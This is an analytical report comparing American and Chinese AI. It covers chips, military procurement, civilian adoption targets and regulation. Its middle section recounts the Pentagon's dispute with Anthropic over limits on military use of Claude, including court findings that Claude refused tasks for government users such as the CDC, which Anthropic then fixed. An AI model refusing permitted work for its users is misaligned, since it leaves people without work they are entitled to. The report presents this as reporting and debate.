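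The export controls have probably preserved a large American lead in hardware, and should continue to do so until about 2030. They have delayed Chinese models much less. The argument that the controls speed up China's independence in chips is stronger for the 2030s, when Chinese-made lithography machines may be ready and Huawei will have had years of sales to customers with little choice but to buy from it.

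### Electricity, factories and drone parts

China's advantages lie outside the chips themselves. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, where developers face political and practical obstacles to new data centres. Cheap, plentiful power can make up for inefficient chips. Horinger now uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and Epoch AI projects that a building due to open there in early 2028, with newer Huawei chips, will need about 3.6. But power cannot make up for a shortage of chips, so this advantage will matter more if Huawei's output grows.

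China's manufacturing advantage already matters for drones. The Chinese company DJI makes most of the world's small civilian drones, and the factories that supply its motors, batteries and cameras could also supply an army. American drone makers depend on some of the same materials as Chinese ones. China produces about 80 per cent of the world's natural graphite, which is used in batteries, and its export controls cover rare earths including dysprosium and terbium, which help motor magnets stay strong when hot.

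China is also vulnerable, because so much of what its factories make contains chips. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. But the Pentagon cannot count on the truce for its supplies. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China still prohibits exports of the affected minerals to American military users. If Congress approved the billions that the Pentagon wants for drones, manufacturers would have to find many of these minerals outside China or buy them through other countries.

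## How each military buys AI and puts it into service

A model or a drone adds to a country's military strength only once a unit has it and can use it. American suppliers get their products into service through security checks and contracts, and sometimes a dispute over which uses the supplier will allow. Chinese suppliers respond to requests that the PLA publishes, and the public record usually ends with the contract award. It is therefore much easier to learn what American forces use than what Chinese forces use.

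### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

Hegseth set out his order to adopt AI in a strategy memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, one of three that day according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). He wrote that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". Alignment means how reliably a model does what people intend. The memo contains several new rules:

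- The armed forces should get the newest models within 30 days of public release, and the Pentagon will treat this as a main criterion when it chooses suppliers.
- An office that refuses to share data with the Chief Digital and AI Office must justify the refusal within seven days.
- A new board meets monthly and can waive internal requirements that no law imposes.
- By early July 2026, contracts for AI services had to let the Pentagon put the product to "any lawful use".

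The 30-day rule suits companies that already have a security clearance. Anthropic needed 18 months of vetting to get one, so a newcomer with a better model would probably miss the deadline with its first product. The memo also calls for open systems, whose parts any supplier can replace. Defense One (2026) reported that this should help start-ups.

Hegseth chose seven projects to prove the approach and wanted a first demonstration of each by July. Swarm Forge pairs elite combat units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting with AI. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, for tasks from planning campaigns to striking targets. The other five cover simulation, intelligence, deterrence and office work.

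GenAI.mil, a website that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial models, has produced the most visible results. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, then added xAI's Grok and, in February 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to the blog post *every marine ai warrior* (2026), the site had more than a million users within about two months. That is about a third of the Pentagon's three million staff, but the figure counts one-time and daily users alike.

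The memo also bars models with "ideological 'tuning'". In October the Pentagon gave its buyers standard contract language for a related White House policy, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. Suppliers may have to disclose how they filter or steer a model's answers, and a supplier that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. The White House rules do not apply to national security systems, so they may not cover the models most important in combat.

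### How one American model reached combat

Anthropic's Claude is the best-documented example of an American model in military use, because the company sued the Pentagon and the case put much of the history on record. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these steps:

1. **Clearance.** The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months, then gave it a Top Secret clearance.
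2. **Certification.** In June 2025 the government approved Claude for its most sensitive unclassified work.
3. **Agreement.** In July 2025 the Chief Digital and AI Office signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer.
4. **Delivery.** Military users reached Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms.

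Intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025.

One of the platforms was Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies. Poulson, in *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude*, relays reports that Claude was one of the language models inside Maven when, starting in late February 2026, American forces carried out more than 2,000 strikes on Iran in 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. These figures do not show what Claude contributed to any one strike. On 28 February an American missile hit an elementary school and killed more than 100 children. Poulson does not attribute the choice of that target to Claude.

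### The dispute over "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to drop all its limits on use. Anthropic already let the military use Claude in ways it forbade ordinary customers, including for offensive cyber operations. It agreed to drop most of the remaining limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

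Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, writing that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon replied that the law sets the limits and a supplier should not add its own. Thubron's *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label* quotes an official as saying the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Michael made the same point on television in November, asking "who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?"

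Anthropic argued that the law allows too much surveillance, so a promise to stay within the law does not address its objection. The Pentagon's case is stronger on weapons. Anthropic based that objection on what Claude could do at the time, so a better model might have resolved it. But the company would still have decided when a model was good enough, and few defence ministries would let a supplier make that decision.

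On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is essential.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon six months to comply, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. No American company had been labelled a supply-chain risk before, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic as supply-chain risk*. That weekend American forces reportedly used Claude in the attack on Iran.

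### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge each in a different court. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the courts could reach different outcomes because the laws set different tests.

| | Defence procurement law (Title 10) | 2018 supply-chain security law |
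|---|---|---|
| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | District court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Effect by November 2026 | None, because the court set it aside | Keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems and defence contract work |

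In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that Hegseth had punished Anthropic for criticising the government, which violates the constitutional right to free speech. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes. But the Pentagon kept negotiating after the ban and told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close", which she found inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

The D.C. Circuit majority held that a company manipulates a model by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges also found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The dissenting judge thought this law also required bad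 intent.

The courts also weighed similar evidence differently. The California court found that Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude Gov and has no technical means of enforcing its contract limits. The appeals court stressed that Claude had refused tasks for government users and might do so again during an operation. One refusal involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. That case is weak evidence about a version made for national security work, because the CDC is a civilian health agency and was using the commercial version.

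The appeals court's other example is more serious. According to Steptoe, the government showed that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms. Amodei has said the company never objected to particular operations.

The ruling could affect suppliers of many other goods and services. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection would now count as a supply chain risk.

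By July 2026 the Pentagon was enforcing the ban on its contractors. Mondaq's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* describes demands that contractors find Claude in their work, remove it and certify that they no longer use it. Forms and deadlines varied by office, and some large contractors wrote their own versions for their suppliers. These demands relied on the 2018 law, so Lin's August ruling changed little for contractors. It concerned the other designation, which she had already suspended in March.

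### Where the ban stood in November

The Pentagon's chief information officer gave it 180 days to remove Claude, a deadline that fell around the start of September. On 11 September the Pentagon was still moving classified work to other models and expected to finish by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. OpenAI had agreed in the spring to supply ChatGPT for classified use, according to Gamereactor's *Pentagon officially labels Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

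After the appeals ruling, a spokesperson said the Pentagon "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", as reported in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. Michael gave a narrower answer on 20 November, saying the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities", for its supply chain or for anything that Anthropic refuses to allow, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

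That wording does not rule out cyber work, so some use may continue. According to Poulson, the Financial Times reported in June that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model for cyberattacks. Michael had called Mythos "a separate national security moment" in May.

The rest of the administration has been less strict. The Federal Communications Commission restarted a small $1 trial of Claude in July. In September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

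On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects this one to, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

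### Cheap drones and a new command

The Pentagon buys small drones through repeated contests. Under a programme called Drone Dominance, announced in December 2025, it plans to buy about 340,000 one-way attack drones for $1 billion. Soldiers fly each company's drone in trials, and the companies that do best get orders. The $53.6 billion request for fiscal 2027 is also called Drone Dominance but covers far more.

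The Pentagon plans to buy drones in four rounds over about two years. It wanted 30,000 from 12 companies at $5,000 each in the first round, and wants 150,000 from five companies at $2,300 each in the last. The average price across all four rounds is just under $3,000 per drone. The 2025 reconciliation law funds the drones, so the purchase does not depend on the stalled $350 billion bill.

The 340,000 figure is a purchasing target, and units will have received fewer drones than that until the last round ends. It also is not a count of autonomous weapons, because many cheap drones of this type are each steered by a pilot through a video link.

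Repeated contests suit drones, which go out of date within months, but units also need operators, training and a plan for using the drones together. Several services and offices now run their own drone projects. The Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to unite them, and DefenseScoop reported in December that the Pentagon wants it to begin operating by October 2027. If both schedules hold, many of the drones will be delivered before the command is operating.

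### From a PLA request to an award

A PLA purchase that becomes public starts with a request for proposals. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They found no request for a major weapons system. Most of the requests they studied had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. That is enough time to build a prototype but rarely enough to build equipment that a whole army can rely on, so the PLA seems to be trying many ideas cheaply.

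Some of the requests were ambitious. One was for software that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for tools to predict social unrest from news and social media, to make and detect deepfakes, or to recognise people by their walk.

The requests are very explicit about sensitive technology. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA writes them this way to attract commercial suppliers that have not worked with it before. The requests are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually, so other researchers cannot easily check its examples.

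Companies and institutes then submit bids, and the PLA publishes an award notice that names the winner and at most three of the strongest bidders. McFaul and colleagues explain that a small contract can be worth having because it can lead to contracts that the PLA offers only by invitation.

iFlytek Digital, a company with close ties to the speech-recognition firm iFlytek, won 20 PLA contracts in two years, including one for a system to process and translate speech and another for decision support. An outsider can tell from the public notices that the PLA chose the company, but not whether the software arrived on time, worked or reached a unit.

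CSET's two collections contain about three requests for every award, but this ratio does not show what share of requests failed. The award data lack a set of notices from early 2023, some awards may never become public, and CSET did not match requests to awards.

In 2025 Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders that named DeepSeek and only one that named Alibaba's Qwen. A dozen is a small share of the thousands of AI requests, but a tender need not name the model inside a product, so the PLA may use DeepSeek more widely. Because DeepSeek's models are open-weight, a dispute like Anthropic's could not cut the PLA off from a model it already had.

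### Who wins the PLA's contracts

McFaul and colleagues counted 1,560 organisations that won at least one of the 2,857 contracts, and looked closely at the 338 that won two or more. Of those, 243 (72 per cent) are companies that report no state ownership, most of them young. But 11 of the 15 most successful bidders are state-owned firms or research institutions with established ties to the defence sector.

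Many newer companies win contracts, but each wins only a few small ones. The table covers the 338 repeat winners.

| Type of supplier | Contracts won | Total value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned firms | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Newer companies | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
| Research institutions | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |

The figure of 410 is an estimate based on the other figures for state-owned firms. The values cover only contracts with a published price. State-owned firms won about a quarter of these contracts but 63 per cent of the money. The newer companies won an average of three contracts each, while China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned maker of military electronics, won 90.

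CSET's counting method widens the contrast because it credited subsidiaries' contracts to the parent company where it could. CETC has dozens of research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries, but appears as one very successful winner. If CSET had counted these units separately, CETC would rank lower, and there would probably be more state-owned entities among the 338.

State and private suppliers are also hard to tell apart. CSET treats a company as non-state if it does not report state ownership. It therefore counts iFlytek Digital as non-state, although iFlytek itself has links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and played a key part in government surveillance in Xinjiang and Tibet.

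All three types of supplier won just over 60 per cent of the contracts they bid for. McFaul and colleagues see this as a sign that state-owned firms face real competition, but it is weak evidence. The study selected these suppliers because they had won at least twice, so their success rates are bound to look high, and the notices omit weaker bidders. A young company could also win 61 per cent of the small software jobs it bids for without competing with CETC for a large project.

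### What each military has in service

The table gives the furthest stage, from tender through display and delivery to use, for which there is good public evidence.

| Area | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | Used in combat, with about 340,000 small ones planned | In service, with newer types on display in September 2025 |
| Swarms | Experiments, including Swarm Forge | Tenders, including one for control of 80 aircraft |
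| Data analysis | In use, with language models since 2024 | Tenders and awards |
| Command software | Used in combat, in Maven | Tenders and awards for decision support |
| Combat experience | Two decades of operations, and Iran in 2026 | No major war since 1979 |

The parade in Beijing included ground vehicles, undersea drones and drones built to fly alongside fighter jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. A drone's appearance in a parade shows that a factory can build the airframe, but not how many military units have the drone or whether it can fly a mission without constant help from a pilot.

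The American lead is clearest in command software, because Maven has a public record of use in war and no Chinese system does. The lead is least certain in drones, because China has many drones in service and a much bigger civilian industry to draw on. Chinese command software may be more advanced than it appears in the table, since the PLA would probably keep its best systems out of public tenders.

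Hegseth's memo describes combat data as a core American advantage, the product of two decades of operations "that no other military can replicate". Such records are useful for training and testing a targeting model. But many come from Iraq and Afghanistan, where the enemy had no modern navy or air force, so they would help less in finding Chinese ships or aircraft. The memo also orders military offices to stop withholding data from developers, which suggests that much of this advantage was going unused.

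### Where each system is weak

The Pentagon depends on companies that can afford to turn it down. Anthropic told the appeals court that the ban could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. Eight months later it went public at a value of almost $2 trillion. Hegseth told the company that he had "many other vendors to choose from", and GenAI.mil does offer three rival models. But employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on Anthropic's side, so staff at those companies may resist similar demands.

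The Pentagon could avoid such refusals by running open-weight models on its own computers, as Chinese military suppliers can. But it would then have to use weaker American models or accept the security risk of Chinese ones.

American acquisition is also still slow, despite the memo's emphasis on speed. A company can spend 18 months getting a clearance, and the Pentagon needed more than six months to replace one supplier's model. Treating a contract dispute as a security threat may make this worse. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, warned that doing so could make it harder for the government to buy the best technology, according to Thubron.

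The PLA wants decision-support software partly to make up for what it sees as weaknesses in its officer corps, according to Probasco and colleagues. But officers who are too inexperienced to plan well may also fail to spot the software's bad recommendations. The PLA has little combat data of its own, so it has to train and test such software mostly on exercises and simulations, which may leave out the confusion and deception of a real war.

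Chinese specialists recognise some of these problems. When CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles in 2024, it found defence experts worried about the quality of military data and about relying on systems whose reasoning they cannot inspect. That distrust may delay the PLA's use of AI but could also keep some unreliable software away from weapons.

Corruption and purges add to the uncertainty. Li Shangfu ran the PLA's equipment department before he became defence minister, and the Party expelled him in 2024 for taking bribes. A contract award is poor evidence that the best product won if officials are selling contracts. Officials who have seen colleagues purged may also hesitate to approve anything unproven.

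China's many small contracts limit the money lost on any one failure, but they create extra work later. The PLA gave AI contracts to at least 1,560 organisations in two years, and each prototype that succeeds still has to exchange data with radars, command posts and other software.

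## Government orders to adopt AI in the civilian economy

China's AI Plus plan, which the State Council released in August 2025, sets national targets for how widely AI should spread through the civilian economy. The United States has no such targets, and its government leaves most decisions about adoption to companies.

### What the 70 per cent target means

The State Council wants AI in six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Governance alone includes government paperwork, disaster warnings, policing and control of the internet. The plan sets goals for three dates:

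- by 2027, a "penetration rate" above 70 per cent for new-generation smart terminals and AI agents;
- by 2030, a rate above 90 per cent;
- by 2035, an "intelligent economy and smart society", with no figure attached.

A terminal here is a device people use to access digital services. The plan's examples are connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home devices and wearables.

The plan's 70 per cent target for 2027 is for devices and agents, and it obliges nobody to use either. It is often misread as requiring 70 per cent of the population to use AI. *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer 2025), a Carnegie Endowment commentary, applies the 2030 figure of 90 per cent to the economy, but the plan has no target for the share of companies, workers or output.

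Even for devices, the target could refer to the share sold with AI, the share in use that have it, or the share whose owners use it. If 70 per cent of the phones sold in 2027 had a built-in AI agent, a much smaller share of the phones in use would have one, because people keep phones for years. Some owners would never open the agent. Agents are harder still to count, because they are software with no obvious total to divide by. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian think tank, found no official guidance on how to measure penetration.

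Chinese planners can write measurable targets. The annex to their plan for 5G mobile networks, *关键任务指标* ("Key Task Indicators"), defines each rate as a fraction. For example, it sets a target of 45 per cent for the share of large and medium-sized industrial companies that use 5G in their operations.

In 2026 Chinese ministries introduced national standards that define and grade AI devices and explain how to test them, according to China Electronics News (2026). The standards could settle which phones count as AI phones, but not whether to count phones sold or phones in use, or how to count agents. Nobody can check the 2027 target as written, so Beijing could choose a convenient definition and announce that it had met the target.

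### How a target reaches a factory

A State Council opinion sets goals for ministries and provinces and leaves them to decide how to meet them. MIIT published its plan for manufacturing in January 2026, and an education plan followed in April (translated in CSET's *"AI + Education" Action Plan*, 2026). Under the manufacturing plan, officials are to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises, produce 1,000 industrial agents and 100 datasets, and spread 500 typical uses of AI by 2027.

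The plan could affect a medium-sized pump maker, for instance, in several ways. Experts sent by the ministry could assess how ready the factory is for AI and suggest uses for it, such as spotting faulty castings. The city could give the factory vouchers for compute or model use, which would make AI cheaper to try. Large companies owned by the central government are supposed to adopt AI first and open their plants to AI suppliers, so the pump maker could later buy software already tested at a state steelworks. If the project went well, the ministry might name the factory as a benchmark for others to copy.

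China's industry minister told the legislature that "AI + Manufacturing" was mandatory, according to City News Service's *As China Maps the Future, AI Keeps Popping Up Everywhere*. The plan's provisions on companies are milder, mostly directing officials to "encourage", "guide" and "support" them. The ministry itself picks the 1,000 benchmark enterprises, so it can reach that number even if few other factories adopt AI.

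### The five-year plan and officials' careers

China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, in March 2026 (Nishanth P, *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare*, 2026). The plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments.

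The new plan repeats the six fields of AI Plus but not the 70 and 90 per cent targets. EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, lists 20 main indicators, none of them for AI adoption. The closest is the share of GDP from core digital industries, which should rise from 10.5 per cent in 2024 to 12.5 per cent in 2030.

Eight of the 20 indicators are binding, including those for carbon emissions and grain, and the government assigns responsibility for each. Industrial goals are only indicative, meaning officials are supposed to create good conditions for reaching them. A goal for AI adoption would almost certainly be indicative too.

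Local officials still have reasons to pursue AI adoption. Provinces must submit their own development plans to the National Development and Reform Commission, which checks them against the national plan, and every region must report its progress to the Party leadership. The national plan also promises more precise performance reviews for officials, though it sets no AI quota for them.

Officials often respond to such pressure by doing whatever is easiest to count. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina collection, blames digital targets for the local rush to build data centres. The new plan tries to correct this by giving central planners more say over where data centres go.

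The five-year plan also calls for "exploring pathways towards general AI". *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026) repeats the view that Beijing is not pursuing AGI, and one phrase in about 180 pages is only weak evidence against that view.

### What Washington does instead

The nearest American equivalent to AI Plus is the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. Chorzempa finds that both plans treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and aim to spread it quickly. They differ most over the role of the state. The American plan relies mainly on deregulation, while under China's plan the government organises supplies of chips, computing power and data.

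The US government's direct orders to adopt AI apply mainly to its own agencies. In April 2025 the White House budget office told them to appoint chief AI officers, publish AI strategies and remove obstacles to using AI. The Action Plan added that federal employees whose work could benefit from a frontier model should have access to one.

The General Services Administration, the government's central buyer, then negotiated deals for all agencies at once. In August 2025 it announced that they could use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for about a year for $1 or less. Agencies risk little by trying a model at that price, but how much they are willing to pay will become clear only when the offer ends. The deals also left agencies exposed to politics, since Trump ordered all of them in February 2026 to stop using Claude.

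The Genesis Mission, which Trump ordered in November 2025, comes closer to Chinese-style direction. It directs the Department of Energy to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for AI research. This resembles the science part of AI Plus, but it does little to get AI into factories or hospitals.

Elsewhere, adoption often starts with employees. In a survey of small-business workers for the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation, 19 per cent said that staff trying out tools had driven adoption at their company, and 11 per cent credited direction from the company, according to MH&L's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*.

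### How many companies and people use AI

Estimates of the share of American companies using AI range from about 20 to 86 per cent. The best source for companies of all sizes is a Census Bureau survey, run every two weeks, that asks whether a business has used AI in any function in the past two weeks. In early May 2026, 19.8 per cent had, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By July the share was 21.7 per cent, according to an analysis of the same survey cited in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking* (2026). Until November 2025 the survey asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", so the older figures are not comparable.

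The Census figure is low partly because a corner shop counts as much as a large bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper based on the same survey, weighted companies by number of employees, which raised the estimate of AI use around the start of 2026 from 18 to 32 per cent. It also found that 57 per cent of the companies using AI used it in three or fewer business functions.

A survey of executives found that 78 per cent of American companies used some kind of AI, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026). The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of small businesses that had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme used AI, but only 15 per cent of these businesses had fully integrated it into their main operations. Because they had all been through the programme, they are a poor guide to other companies.

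China officially counted 602 million generative AI users in December 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). The count had passed 700 million by mid-2026, according to Global Times' *China's generative AI user base exceeds 700 million in H1* (2026).

Figures for AI use in Chinese industry conflict. China Innovation Watch's *China Gen-AI Market Insights April 2026* (2026) cites an estimate by the research company IDC that AI use among industrial companies rose from 9.6 per cent in 2024 to 47.5 per cent in 2025. In December 2026, however, an MIIT official put it at just over 30 per cent of manufacturers above a set size, according to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). Another official had also given a figure of "over 30 per cent" in July, but for large and medium-sized enterprises, according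 to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026).

The gap probably comes from different definitions, since Chinese factories are unlikely to have stopped using AI in 2026. The ministry's figure is safer to use, because China's planning agency was already citing the 47.5 per cent in August 2025, four months before the year ended.

| Who | Date | Rate | What counts as use |
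|---|---|---|---|
| US companies | May 2026 | 19.8% | Any business function, past two weeks |
| US companies with at least 250 employees | Early 2026 | 37% | The same |
| US companies, according to executives | Around the end of 2025 | 78% | Any AI technology |
| US workers | November 2025 | About 41% | Generative AI for work |
| US working-age adults | 2025 | 54.6% | Generative AI |
| China's population | December 2025 | 42.8% | Generative AI, past six months |
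| China's population | Mid-2026 | Over 50% | Generative AI |
| Larger Chinese manufacturers | December 2026 | Over 30% | AI technologies, not further defined |

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) gives the figure for American workers, and a Federal Reserve survey cited by China Innovation Watch gives the one for working-age adults. The survey figure makes the American lead among individuals look larger than it is, because the Chinese rates also include children and pensioners in the population. Adoption among larger companies looks about level in the two countries, although the American figures cover every industry and the Chinese figure covers only manufacturing.

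### Does state direction give China an advantage?

Several prominent Americans want the United States to put more effort into practical uses of AI, as China does. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites Jack Shanahan, a retired general, and the legal writer Kevin Frazier. CSIS accepts that the two countries are heading in different directions but thinks the contrast hides harder questions, such as how deep each country's capital markets are.

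Driverless taxis are the strongest evidence for a Chinese advantage. They operate in more than 20 Chinese cities, while American authorities have allowed commercial services in only six, according to the law professor Angela Zhang in the DigiChina collection. American companies had started testing years earlier. Driverless taxis need permission to use public roads and rules on who pays after a crash, and Beijing can get its ministries and cities to settle both quickly.

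Government orders help less when the obstacle is inside an organisation, even among the organisations that Beijing should find easiest to instruct. Schaefer quotes a Chinese state think tank's estimate that only about 28 per cent of Chinese computing users had moved to cloud services, against roughly 60 per cent in the United States. She attributes the gap to state-owned companies and government agencies, which prefer to keep their own servers.

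State direction also explains little of the growth in consumer use. The number of Chinese people using generative AI rose by 353 million in 2025, but the government did not release AI Plus until late August. Technology companies had their own reasons to recruit users. According to People's Daily Online's *'AI milk tea' a taste of new smart economy* (2026), Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu have spent tens of billions of yuan on subsidies, including very cheap drinks for people who order through a chatbot.

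China therefore seems to have an advantage in AI uses that depend on permits, roads and public infrastructure, but there is little sign of one in the wider economy so far.

### Why AI Plus may stall

Singer predicted in September 2025 that AI Plus would fall short. He compared it with Internet Plus, a similar campaign of the mid-2010s, in which Beijing signalled what it wanted and local governments and private investors supplied the money. Mobile payments and food delivery already worked by then, so companies mainly needed cash to find customers. A hospital, by contrast, may need years to fit an AI system to its records, procedures and legal duties. That requires investors who will leave their money in place that long, and Chinese venture funding had just fallen to its lowest level in a decade. Singer also doubted that indebted local governments could supply the missing money.

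Investment has since risen again. Chinese AI companies raised about 250 billion yuan (some $37 billion) in the first half of 2026, 82 per cent more than in all of 2025, according to Global Times. But the number of deals was only 78 per cent of the 2025 total, so the average deal more than doubled in size. Much of the increase probably went to large developers such as DeepSeek, not to the companies that adapt software to a hospital's records.

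Singer's point about integration has held up better. Even Global Times, a state newspaper, reported in December 2026 that high deployment costs and scattered uses were still holding back large-scale use of AI. For example, a tool that finds cracks in castings may need new data and cameras before it can inspect cloth. Local government debt also limits how many vouchers cities can afford, and the five-year plan itself describes containing that debt as a heavy task.

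The evidence of progress is strongest in factories and robotics. Robotics received 38 per cent of Chinese venture investment in AI in 2025, according to China Innovation Watch. In a paper summarised by the HBS AI Institute, Meg Rithmire and Hao Chen write that China treats AI as an input to production that can reshape factories and logistics. MIIT also counts more than 400 models of humanoid robot, though that figure does not measure how many robots do useful work. Singer himself counts industrial robotics among China's real strengths.

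Wide use may also bring little benefit at first. In the executives' survey of about 6,000 companies in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, 89 per cent reported that AI had not affected their productivity over the previous three years. No comparable survey seems to exist for China. If Chinese companies have had similar results, a high adoption rate in 2027 would not mean much extra growth by then.

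### What civilian adoption gives an army

Civilian AI adoption helps a military most by improving manufacturing. MIIT's plan calls for AI in the design and production of ships, large aircraft and drones. A shipyard that uses AI to schedule welding can build both ferries and frigates faster, and a robot maker trains engineers who could later work on military vehicles. The five-year plan also promises better channels for the PLA to adopt civilian technology, and common standards for military and civilian equipment.

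Much civilian use has no such value. A model that takes milk tea orders does not help detect submarines, and one that inspects phone screens has not been trained on images of camouflaged missile launchers. Military AI also does not require high civilian adoption. When American forces used AI command software against Iran in early 2026, fewer than one in five American companies used AI.

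## How each country regulates civilian AI

A Chinese company must get approval from the internet regulator before offering a new chatbot to the public. An American company needs no such approval, although the federal government showed in June 2026 that it could force a model off the market within hours. The most detailed binding rules on catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, come from American states.

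### A chatbot's route to the public in China

The main Chinese rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration and six other bodies issued in July 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file with the regulator. Officials interpret that condition broadly enough to include almost any general chatbot.

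A start-up in Hangzhou with a new chatbot would go through roughly these steps:

1. **Testing.** The start-up, or a testing firm it hires, checks the training data and the model's answers against a national standard.
2. **Provincial review.** It sends the results to the Cyberspace Administration's provincial office, along with its test questions and its list of blocked keywords. Officials there put their own questions to the model.
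3. **National review.** The provincial office passes the file to Beijing, which can send it back for changes.
4. **Release.** The regulator adds the chatbot to a public list, and the start-up displays the filing number in its app.

In China, getting an AI model onto the regulator's list often takes months. An app that only calls a model already on the list goes through a simpler provincial registration. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

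In practice, China's "filing" requirement works as a licence rather than a notification, because a company can't launch its product until the regulator accepts the file. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, describes the result as a government veto over which AI products Chinese citizens can use.

### What the Chinese tests cover

China's testing standard began as a technical document in 2024 and became a national standard in November 2025. The 2024 version lists 31 risks. Eight come under "core socialist values", a heading that covers terrorism and pornography as well as calls to overthrow the state or split the country. Nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial misconduct, violations of rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

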